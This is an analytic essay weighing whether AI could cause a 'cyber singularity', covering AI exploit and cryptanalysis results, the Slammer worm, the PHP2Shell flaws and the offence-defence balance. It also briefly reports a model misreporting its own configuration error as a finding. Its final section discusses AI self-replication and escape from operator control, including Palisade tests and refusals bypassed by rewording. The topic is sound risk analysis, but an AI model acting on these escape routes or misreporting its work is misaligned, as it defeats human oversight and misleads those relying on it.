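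These results came from a version of Astra with expanded cyber access, not the one ordinary users get. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It said in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable has safeguards that block dangerous cyber and biology tasks, and only a few trusted partners could use Mythos. The Mythos score is the relevant one for the skill premise, because safeguards limit what users can get from a model without removing the underlying skill. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, had the strongest overall cyber skills of any model Anthropic had released by September 2026, and beat Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card.

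Older tests no longer measure these models well. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, found that scores were close to the maximum on several benchmarks used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. This hid a large gap between the two models at writing exploits, which became visible once harder tests such as ExploitBench came out.

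### The weaker evidence on defence

Attackers and defenders both benefit from finding flaws, so some of the evidence on attack also applies to defence. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. The team found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder pose as another user. The models worked alongside engineering and security staff, so this success doesn't show that AI surpasses people at defence.

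The results on patching are less impressive. Endor Labs, a security company, tested whether AI agents could change real code to fix a vulnerability without breaking what the code did. Fable 5 scored 59.8 per cent on keeping the software working but only 19.0 per cent on security. This is a vendor's own benchmark, and Fable's cyber safeguards may have held the model back. Still, the gap is unsurprising, because an agent can run a program's tests to see whether it still works but often has no comparable test for every way an attacker might get in. Machine-checked proofs, which AI has begun to write, could narrow that gap for some kinds of flaw.

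The biggest gap in the evidence is on detection. AISI planned to add monitoring and live responses to its ranges, but the ranges described above had neither, so they could not show whether an AI defender would notice an intruder sooner than a person would. The skill premise therefore has much less evidence behind it for defence than for attack.

The comparison with people is also less clear when people use AI. A model that outperforms every unaided security expert might not outperform an expert who has the same model, or a slightly older one, running on every machine in the building. The premise that AI surpasses people could therefore be literally true while human defenders remained far from helpless.

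### HAWK

The clearest case of AI doing something specialists had failed to do comes from cryptography. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. An international team that included Leo Ducas designed it to remain secure against future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

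Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK that Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the number of bits cuts the work to its square root. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The exponent fell by slightly less than half, but this still reduced the number of steps by a factor of about 67 million.

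HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its security depends on it being hard to work out how two descriptions of a lattice correspond. Some lattices have hidden symmetries, which are ways of moving the whole grid so that it lands exactly on itself. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a suitable symmetry could use it in an attack. They had not established whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently, but Mythos Preview found one.

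The model worked as a team of agents that could read published research and run calculations. One agent rejected the key idea as unworkable. A second agent pursued it, and after they exchanged messages, both concluded that the attack worked. A human researcher supervised them but was not an expert in lattices and mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The agents then wrote code that carried out the attack from start to finish, which made the result comparatively easy to check.

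Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no real system at risk. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack. The larger versions of HAWK remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would have restored the original security, but it would also have removed many of HAWK's advantages over its competitors.

This is stronger evidence than the timed tests, because specialists had a good reason to look for the weakness and had missed it. But comparing 60 hours with two years overstates the model's advantage, because several agents worked in parallel and nobody knows how many hours the human reviewers spent on HAWK. People have also done more damage to other candidates. Human cryptographers completely broke SIKE, a scheme in an earlier competition, with an attack that ran in an hour on a laptop.

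Anthropic's second result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to judge the full cipher's security margin. Mythos Preview sped up the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still impractical because it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) called the HAWK and AES results "very different in quality".

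The AES work also shows how much the model still depended on people. At first it did not attempt an attack, responding that AES was too well studied for anyone to find anything new. A researcher, who contributed no cryptography, told it to look for original ideas, picked the seven-round version as the target, and intervened again when the model drifted towards easy attacks or proposed switching to another cipher. The model had its attack after about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct.

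In later work, Mythos Preview broke 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. On several other widely studied designs, including the SHA-1 hash function, its gains were less than tenfold. The results support Anthropic's claim that the model can do cryptographic research at the level of top experts, but they don't yet show that it can do so reliably or choose worthwhile problems on its own.

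### Better than people at what?

AI could surpass people at cybersecurity without meeting Ebrahim's definition of a cyber singularity, which requires AI that surpasses human intelligence. Chess computers have played better than any human for decades, but they can't do most other things. Cybersecurity is much broader than chess, but it is still one field.

Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. It grades the output by the standard it applies to employees, and a score of 100 per cent means it would be willing to hand the task over to the AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October 2026, reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the following month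 that none of six models tested, including newer versions of both, met the standard.

The models did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. The experiment's output would not have revealed the mistake, whereas a hacker who makes a comparable error usually finds out at once because the exploit doesn't work. This difference in feedback may be the main reason the same models look superhuman in one setting and unreliable in another.

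Epoch's result is somewhat weaker evidence of AI's limits than it seems. The institute removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. If Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them, it is not surprising that models fail all the rest. Epoch also judges models by the standard of specialists doing their own jobs, which most people would presumably fail to meet too. Whether AI has "surpassed human intelligence" depends partly on whether it is compared with a typical person or with the best person in each field.

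The Remote Labor Index provides evidence consistent with Epoch's. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects. That is a steep rise from the best agent's 2.5 per cent when the index began, but the professional still did better on about five projects in six.

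The evidence from biology is more mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card on an exercise in which scientists used Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. The card also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", including a tendency to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work.

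Poor judgment could matter in cyberspace too. An intruder in a defended network has to decide when to wait, which alarms matter and whether a tempting server is a trap. AISI's ranges did not test these decisions, because they had no defenders and no penalty for being noisy. The weaknesses Epoch found may therefore still affect hacking, but it would be rash to rely on them for long, given how quickly the scores have risen.

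The strong version of the argument requires general superiority, which these tests indicate AI did not have in late 2026. But an AI that was at first better than people only at AI research might acquire the other abilities through the self-improvement loop, so this shortfall counts against the strong version mainly if that loop is slow or weak.

The weak version requires less than superiority over the best human defenders, because an AI that only needs room for itself somewhere can ignore the best-defended networks and look for neglected ones. Mythos Preview could already take over small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. This kind of skill is also likely to spread beyond a few companies. In mid-2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, though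 it cautioned that they might not match the more recent jumps as quickly. The weak version also requires the AI to stay in the machines it has taken over, which is a separate skill. AISI's ranges did not test it, because they ended at the takeover and nobody tried to remove the intruder.

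## Whether attacks can outrun the human response

The speed premise, that AI attacks outrun the human response, depends on how long several steps take. Attackers need time to find a flaw, write an exploit and reach their targets. Defenders need time to write a patch, and usually far more time to install it everywhere. By 2003, attackers had already shown that they could spread an attack across the internet before anyone could react.

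### Slammer

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It picked internet addresses at random and sent a copy of itself to each one. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its growth in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, mainly from traffic to an unused network, which nobody had a legitimate reason to contact.

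A worm that spreads at random follows the logistic equation:

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, from 0 to 1, and da/dt is the rate at which that share grows. K is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per unit of time while almost all vulnerable machines are still clean. The equation multiplies K by a because every infected machine spreads the worm. The factor 1 − a is the share of vulnerable machines that are still clean. It begins close to 1, so early growth is nearly exponential. As it shrinks, more of the worm's copies go to machines that are already infected.

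Early in an outbreak, the number of infected machines doubles every (ln 2)/K. Moore and colleagues measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. That makes K about 0.08 per second, or roughly five new infections a minute for each infected machine. (Their own figure of 7 per minute is the number of doublings in a minute.)

A separate estimate of K gives a similar value. Each infected machine sent about 4,000 copies a second on average, and about 75,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines. Multiplying 4,000 by 75,000 and dividing by 4.3 billion gives 0.07 infections per second. K therefore depends on how fast each infected machine sends copies and how common vulnerable machines are.

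Doubling every 8.5 seconds, the worm would need about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes, to spread from one machine to 75,000. The logistic equation gives a slightly longer time, because uninfected machines become harder to find as fewer remain. Under that equation, the worm would have infected about 130 machines after one minute, less than 0.2 per cent of the total, then 19 per cent after two minutes and 97 per cent after three. An administrator who checked after one minute would probably have found nothing wrong.

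The real worm took longer, infecting more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. After about three minutes it was sending over 55 million copies a second across the internet, and then its growth slowed. If 75,000 machines had each kept up the early average, they would have sent 300 million copies a second, which was more than the networks could carry. Copies of the worm competed for the same connections, and some networks shut down under the load.

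People responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, which was unusually easy to block because it used a channel that little else needed. But by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. The journal version of the study, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), concluded that defences against such worms would have to be automatic.

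Slammer, a 376-byte program with no intelligence, spread faster than administrators anywhere could respond, so this part of the speed premise doesn't require advanced AI. But cable capacity also limited the worm, and a cleverer program could have wasted less of that capacity without adding to it. Slammer contained no destructive code, and the cancelled flights and broken cash machines it caused were mostly side effects of the traffic.

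Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, so defenders who could not respond within ten minutes had already had time to protect their systems.

### What AI adds to speed

Slammer could exploit only one flaw and spread through only one channel, so it couldn't infect patched machines or get through to sites that blocked that channel. An AI agent could look for a second flaw once defenders had closed the first, or change tactics partway through an attack. In the equation, each new flaw supplies a new pool of vulnerable machines and restarts the curve. Defenders would then have to work out how to stop the new wave.

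Using this ability takes time. Slammer was fast partly because it sent out copies of itself without waiting for replies. The Code Red worm of 2001 had to wait for a machine to reply before infecting it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, the slides for a talk on Slammer, puts Code Red's rate at about six attempts a second. The number of machines infected with Code Red doubled only about every 37 minutes. An AI agent that adapts to a machine's response also has to wait for that response, and then work out what to do next. A machine infected with Slammer sent thousands of copies in the time a model takes to write a sentence. A large model also needs far more powerful hardware than a small worm.

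AI therefore speeds up how attacks are prepared and adapted more than how they spread. That could still be enough to outpace human defenders. An agent that takes ten minutes to find a way round a blocked connection is slower than Slammer but much faster than a security team that has to wake somebody up. Yagub Rahimov, a security expert interviewed in *AI expert warns 'machine-speed' cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses* (Sinkewicz, 2026), expects coordinated groups of AI agents to strain defences that depend on people, but sees no need to panic.

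An attack can also outrun the human response by going unnoticed. Slammer's traffic revealed it almost immediately. If a worm spread a thousand times more slowly and its traffic looked ordinary, the number of infected machines would double about every two hours and twenty minutes, and could still reach 75,000 in about a day and a half. Moore and colleagues pointed out that if Slammer had gone silent after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. For the weak version of the argument, in which a capable AI stays in the networks for good, going unnoticed could matter more than speed.

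### The race between exploits and patches

Publishing a patch helps attackers as well as defenders, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. People who run the software then have to install the patch before somebody uses that difference to write an exploit.

Attackers often have a lead. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found that attacks had begun on or before the day the flaw became public for about 32 per cent of the flaws it first saw attackers using in the first half of 2025, up from about 24 per cent in 2024. Defenders are much slower. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, of the flaws it examined in firewalls and other equipment at the edge of company networks, organizations had completely fixed only about 54 per cent over the year, and the median fix took 32 days.

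These figures overstate how far attackers are ahead of defenders on a typical flaw. VulnCheck counts only flaws that attackers are known to have used, and attackers never use most published flaws. A single known attack is enough to put a flaw on the list. The figures are also weak evidence about AI, since human attackers have long exploited flaws before anyone else knew of them. Installing patches faster can't help in those cases, because no patch exists until someone else finds the flaw and fixes it.

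### PHP2Shell

The most revealing test so far came in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, the nickname for two flaws in PHP. PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70 per cent of websites. The flaws were in how it handles memory when an error interrupts a web request, and an attacker who exploited them could run commands on a server without logging in.

The bugs had been in PHP for more than a decade. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers came across them in 2024 but couldn't exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif used AI to help turn them into working exploits. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that researchers at Google-owned Wiz thought AI had let one person do in a week what would once have taken "a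 world-class team months of work". Wiz, which sells security products, gave no measurement to support the comparison. But the bugs had been known for two years without a public exploit, so AI plausibly made a large difference.

Calif reported its findings privately to the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the language. Over the following months, the foundation and the researchers worked to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the public found out. They set the public release for 14:00 UTC on Wednesday 21 October.

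Some attackers knew about the flaws earlier. One of Amazon's honeypots, which are decoy servers used to observe attackers, recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October. In a statement reproduced in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), Amazon said it could not explain how the attacker had learned of them or confirm that the attempt would have worked on a real system. Amazon found the first of several sample exploits about twelve hours before the release. Alspach reported that details had leaked, while Whittaker thought the secret had largely been kept. Both descriptions seem fair, since the leak reached some attackers but gave most of them little time to use it.

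Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that attempts rose to tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by the following day. Many site owners took their sites down while they installed the fix. In Japan, banks and airlines took services offline.

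Very few of the attempts seem to have succeeded. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said on 22 October that they had not seen any succeed. Thomas Caspers, the vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster. But Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo said a team there had built a working exploit in less than a day.

By 26 October, five days after the release, there were still no reports of mass exploitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, which he had deliberately made easy to attack. A laboratory in Delft had counted more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, and the busiest hour so far had been that morning. The security company Palo Alto Networks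 had linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, then withdrawn the claim because it could not confirm how the intruders got in.

More serious reports followed. By 29 October, the monitoring company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (Dream, 2026) described an apparently Chinese campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers in four countries. The attackers had adapted the exploit to one make of firewall and combined it with a second flaw. The security company Dream also found AI coding and hacking tools among the attackers' files. This shows that the attackers had access to AI, but not how much of the work it did.

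There are two main explanations for why the attacks stayed so limited. One is that the large hosts got a head start. The other is that the exploit was unreliable, because it depended on the order in which a server used its memory, and on a busy server other visitors' requests keep changing that order. But that unreliability may have offered only temporary protection. Whittaker said "We got lucky," and SC Media UK reported that the head of the security firm Trail of Bits had described an unreleased exploit that worked on standard servers under load.

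In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The question is hard to settle because a disaster that people prevented can look much like one that was never going to happen. The alarm was justified if the head start prevented a disaster, but if the exploit would have failed on most servers anyway, some sites went offline unnecessarily.

The episode is mixed evidence for the speed premise. Automated attempts went from thousands to millions within a day, far faster than people could have patched servers one by one. But an attempt takes almost no effort, and the number of attempts is a poor guide to the number of break-ins. Months of quiet preparation seem to have mattered more than the first two hours. That preparation was possible only because researchers who wanted the flaws fixed had a working exploit before criminals did, which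 might not happen next time.

The situation looks worse for defenders when servers are updated slowly. The flaws affect versions as far back as PHP 5.4, but PHP 8.1 and older no longer receive regular updates. The foundation supplied code to fix three of the older versions, but somebody still has to install it. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, noted how many servers were running outdated versions. An AI seeking a server to persist on would not need to be fast to find one that nobody has updated for years.

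### The "limited window"

On 27 August 2026, eight weeks before PHP2Shell became public, more than 100 signatories warned of such attacks in an open letter. They said there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences before AI made sophisticated attacks much easier. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that the signatories included the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and that the possible targets ranged from hospitals to technology firms.

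The idea of a window makes sense if defenders can use the strongest models before attackers get anything comparable. AISI found that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of how long the window might last. That is about enough time for one careful disclosure like PHP's, but not enough to replace old equipment in hospitals. Several of the signatories have a commercial interest, because they sell both the models that create the danger and the tools for defending against it. That doesn't make the warning wrong, and they are well placed to know what their unreleased models can do.

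### Patching without people

Defenders can also save time through automation. "Automatic patching" covers both writing a fix and installing it, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other.

AI can already write some fixes. In the August 2025 contest that Schneier, Adkins and Evron describe, AI systems patched 43 of the 54 flaws they found, which the organizers had planted in real open-source software. But the Endor Labs tests mentioned earlier suggest that AI agents' patches often keep the software working but leave it open to attack. Someone has to check the patches, and the maintainers who would do it are short of time. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation receives more and more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. If AI makes it faster to find flaws but not to check fixes, maintainers could fall further behind.

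Installation is partly automatic too. Phones and web browsers usually update themselves, and a hosting company can patch a huge number of customers' sites at once, as DreamHost did during PHP2Shell. Harder cases include software embedded in other products and hospital scanners whose makers have to approve every change. Patching quickly also has risks, so a hospital that waits a week before installing a patch isn't necessarily being careless. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and officials blamed hurried patching for one of the outages of November 2026.

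The most ambitious defence is to prove in advance that a kind of flaw is absent. Unlike a test, which tries a program on only some inputs, a formal proof covers every input it describes. A small, trusted program can check each step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Until recently, such proofs took far too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

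In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that would have made the property false. This is a large advance in scale. Once a proof has ruled out a flaw, defenders don't have to race attackers to patch it.

The proofs guarantee less than a reader might assume from the number 123. One of them, for a library for RISC-V chips, shows that certain test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error as long as they do one thing at a time and the input stays below a set size. It doesn't rule out mistakes in logic unless somebody thinks to state the rule they break. A library is also only one part of an application, and an intruder with a stolen password doesn't need a software flaw. Even so, proofs about memory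 could in principle remove many flaws like the memory-handling mistakes that PHP2Shell began with.

### Whether growing investment favours attack or defence

If AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to find flaws, it isn't obvious which side gains. The offence-defence balance describes whether an advance helps attackers or defenders more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that this balance can shift as both sides invest more. In their models, growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

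A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws. The attacker and the defender search it separately, and each has probability p of finding each flaw. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. The probability that a given flaw is usable is therefore p(1 − p), which has the same form as the worm equation and also peaks at the halfway point, when p is one half. The probability that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰.

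| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 9 per cent |

The attacker rarely finds anything when both sides search badly, but almost always finds something the defender missed when both search fairly well. When both search extremely well, the defender has already fixed nearly everything. If the real world resembles this model, AI could make networks much less safe for some years and then safer than before, without any change in which side has the better AI.

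It is hard to tell how far along the curve PHP is. Some flaws had survived for over a decade in heavily used code, which suggests that defenders had not searched nearly well enough. The surge of discoveries in 2026 fits the dangerous middle period of the model, but it would also occur if software had an almost endless supply of flaws, in which case the safer period might never arrive. Programmers also keep introducing flaws as they write new code, much of it now with AI.

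The example also assumes that finding a flaw is the same as fixing it everywhere. If one machine in ten never receives a patch, finding flaws doesn't protect those machines, and the attacker's chance of getting into them only rises with investment. The gains from better defence would go mostly to well-run networks. That is a serious problem under the weak version, in which the AI needs only some machines, but less so for a bank that patches within the hour.

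### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a scholar of security policy, gives a different reason to doubt that cyberattacks can be both fast and devastating. *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) argues that these attacks are a form of subversion, in which the attacker secretly makes a system do what its owner never intended. Attackers want speed, intense effects and control over those effects, but gaining more of one usually means losing some of the others. Moving quickly leaves less time to learn how an unfamiliar system works. Stronger effects are more likely to expose the attacker or spill over onto the wrong targets. Keeping control requires careful study of the system, which takes time.

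Maschmeyer's evidence comes from Russian operations against Ukraine. The attacks on the power grid in 2015 and 2016 needed long preparation, and the power came back within hours. The 2017 NotPetya outbreak did far more damage, but it spread beyond its makers' control and hit companies around the world, including some in Russia. Slammer fits the same pattern, since it was extremely fast but nobody could control it after its release.

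AI could ease the trilemma, most clearly by reducing the time attackers need to study unfamiliar systems. If an agent can map a network in an hour instead of a month, the attacker gives up less speed for the same degree of control. An agent that watches the results and adjusts might also cause less accidental damage than a worm, which does the same thing everywhere. Mythos Preview took over small practice networks, which suggests that attackers can now study systems faster, although those networks had no defenders.

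Some of the trade-off would remain even with very good AI, because stronger effects are easier to notice and an attacker can't observe a system it hasn't yet reached. The PHP2Shell attacks also roughly fit Maschmeyer's trilemma. The mass attempts were fast and wide but achieved little, while the campaign that Dream described took full control of its targets but reached only 25 servers. A single episode can't show that the trilemma still holds with AI, particularly when nobody knows how much AI the attackers used.

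The trilemma is also less reassuring about a cyber singularity than about war between states. It restrains attackers who care where the damage falls, such as a government that doesn't want its own banks to fail. In a cyber singularity, the people who built the system have already lost control of it, so their wish for restraint no longer limits it. The system's own need for electricity and working computers could still do so. Slammer slowed itself down by clogging the networks it was spreading through, and an AI that depended on data centres would do itself much more harm by bringing those networks down.

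## Whether an AI could spread and keep running outside its operators' control

The Slammer worm took up only 376 bytes, so it could run on any machine with the right flaw. An AI model needs a far more powerful computer, which is the main difficulty for the premise that an AI could spread. The weak version of the argument depends mainly on that premise.

### What a persisting AI would need

The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a full replica as a copy of the model's weights, its application code and its runtime environment (the supporting software it runs on). The code and supporting software are small and mostly free to download, so the main difficulty is copying the weights.

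A leading company's model would have to get its own weights, which are among the company's most valuable assets, past the people who guard them. It could avoid this theft by installing an open-weight model instead. But that model would be a different AI, with its own training and abilities, and even if it received the first model's instructions and notes, it may not carry on as instructed.

An AI could also direct a botnet while running only in its developer's data centre. It would then control machines all over the world without having copied itself to any of them. Its developer could end the operation by switching off the model, which would not work if the AI had copied itself to machines outside the developer's control. It is often unclear whether warnings about AI spreading across the internet refer to remote control of this kind or to self-copying.

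Running copies of an AI requires hardware, which costs money. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) estimate that renting one older data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. Two newer chips cost $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, running a trillion-parameter model on 13 of the newer chips would cost about $285,000 to $455,000 a year.

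*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that AI agents could soon pay for their own operation, and notes that people have already set agents to trade and freelance. Renting hardware for a small model costs $24 to $48 a day, which would be a modest income for a freelancer. But Fable 5, a leading model, matched paid professionals on only about one freelance project in six, and a model small enough to run on one chip would presumably do worse. An agent on hijacked hardware would pay no rent, though the owner might notice a slower machine or a higher electricity bill.

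The AI also has to make up for the copies it loses. Owners wipe, replace, or unplug machines even when they don't know the AI is on them. For the AI to persist, each copy has to produce an average of at least one working successor before somebody removes it.

### Why a model is harder to hide than a worm

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) multiplied by the size of each. Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, in half a byte instead of one or two, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse. The copying times in the table are for a connection of 100 megabits a second, which is common in homes.

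| Parameters | Bytes for each | Memory for the weights | Hardware | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.5 | 4 gigabytes | A laptop | 5 minutes |
| 27 billion | 1 | 27 gigabytes | One 80-gigabyte chip | 36 minutes |
| 122 billion | 1 | 122 gigabytes | Two such chips | 2.7 hours |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 gigabytes | 13 such chips | 22 hours |
| 5 trillion | 1 | 5,000 gigabytes | 63 such chips | 4.6 days |

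These are minimum figures, because a model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. The last row is the most relevant to fears about the strongest AI. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some frontier models, the most capable of their time, may have more than five trillion parameters. A fast link between data centres could transfer such a model in about an hour, so the greater problem is finding 63 suitable chips that are connected to each other and that nobody is watching.

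Even the laptop model is about ten million times the size of the Slammer worm. Home video recorders that a worm can use can't run a trillion-parameter model, however many flaws their software has.

A model too large for one weak device can be divided among several. In research that Anthropic published in October 2026, its staff split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which together ran it slowly. Nolan reported that each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone.

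A divided model is also fragile. If each box holds a unique piece, the model stops whenever any box goes offline. If each of the 15 boxes is available 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available at once only 46 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁵). Spare copies of each piece would help but would require more boxes.

A highly capable AI needs expensive hardware that is usually monitored, while an AI small enough to hide on a laptop is less able to get there and stay. This trade-off eases as small models improve. Air and colleagues tested two open-weight models of the same size from successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen family. The older model copied itself to another machine in none of its 25 runs, and the newer one did so in 4 of 31.

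The trade-off would remain even if small models kept improving, because large models improve too. An escaped small model would still face defenders with larger ones, which is a serious disadvantage when attacking a well-defended bank but not when attacking a neglected office server. Progress in small models therefore supports the weak version of the argument more than the strong one. Also, if a small model's weights are open, no company can withdraw it once people have downloaded it.

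### Tests of self-copying

In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct kind of threat. In 2025 AISI's RepliBench divided the problem into four parts: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing them on new hardware, and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, but a task counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a 7 per cent success rate per try is enough to reach 50 per cent.

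The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, summarized results for that model and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on other tasks varied. The report judged that systems of the time lacked the combination of abilities needed for a loss of control. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, also covered simplified tests of self-replication. According to Air and colleagues, scores on AISI's tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, and AISI saw no model spontaneously attempt to replicate.

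Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together. They told an AI agent to break into a server prepared for the test and set up a working copy of a model there without human help. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model carrying out the task | Weights it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6 per cent) |
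| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16 per cent) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81 per cent) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33 per cent) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own | 9 of 47 (19 per cent) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Its own | 16 of 48 (33 per cent) |

The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months. But the Claude and GPT models installed a weaker model rather than copying themselves, because they couldn't reach their own weights, which were on their developers' computers. The Qwen models did copy themselves. The smaller one did at least as well as the larger, but each had fewer than fifty runs, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

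In a separate demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter model started on a server in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another. Each new copy carried out the next break-in. The whole chain followed from a single instruction and took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The demonstration did not measure how often such a chain succeeds. In separate tests of later steps with the larger Qwen model, 9 per cent of runs succeeded at the second step and 6 per cent at the third.

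Those percentages leave out refusals, which were common. At the third step, the larger Qwen model refused in 327 of 421 runs. Unlike an ordinary worm, a copied model might refuse to spread, which makes a chain of copies less reliable. But refusals are a weak protection, because rewording the task got around some of them and anyone with an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing.

The servers were also much easier targets than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and held a password that gave access to the rest of the machine. The agent knew where to find each server, and every server had chips that could run the model. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding machines on the real internet that have such chips, can be reached, and are weakly defended.

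A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a copy makes one attempt an hour, succeeds 6 per cent of the time, and survives for ten days, the median time companies take to detect an intruder, as cited by Air and colleagues. It would make 240 attempts and produce about 14 successors, so the number of copies would grow quickly. But if only one target in a thousand had suitable chips and a flaw the model could use, the same copy would produce 0.014 successors on average, and the copies would almost certainly die out. Growth depends at least as much on the supply of suitable machines as on the model's skill.

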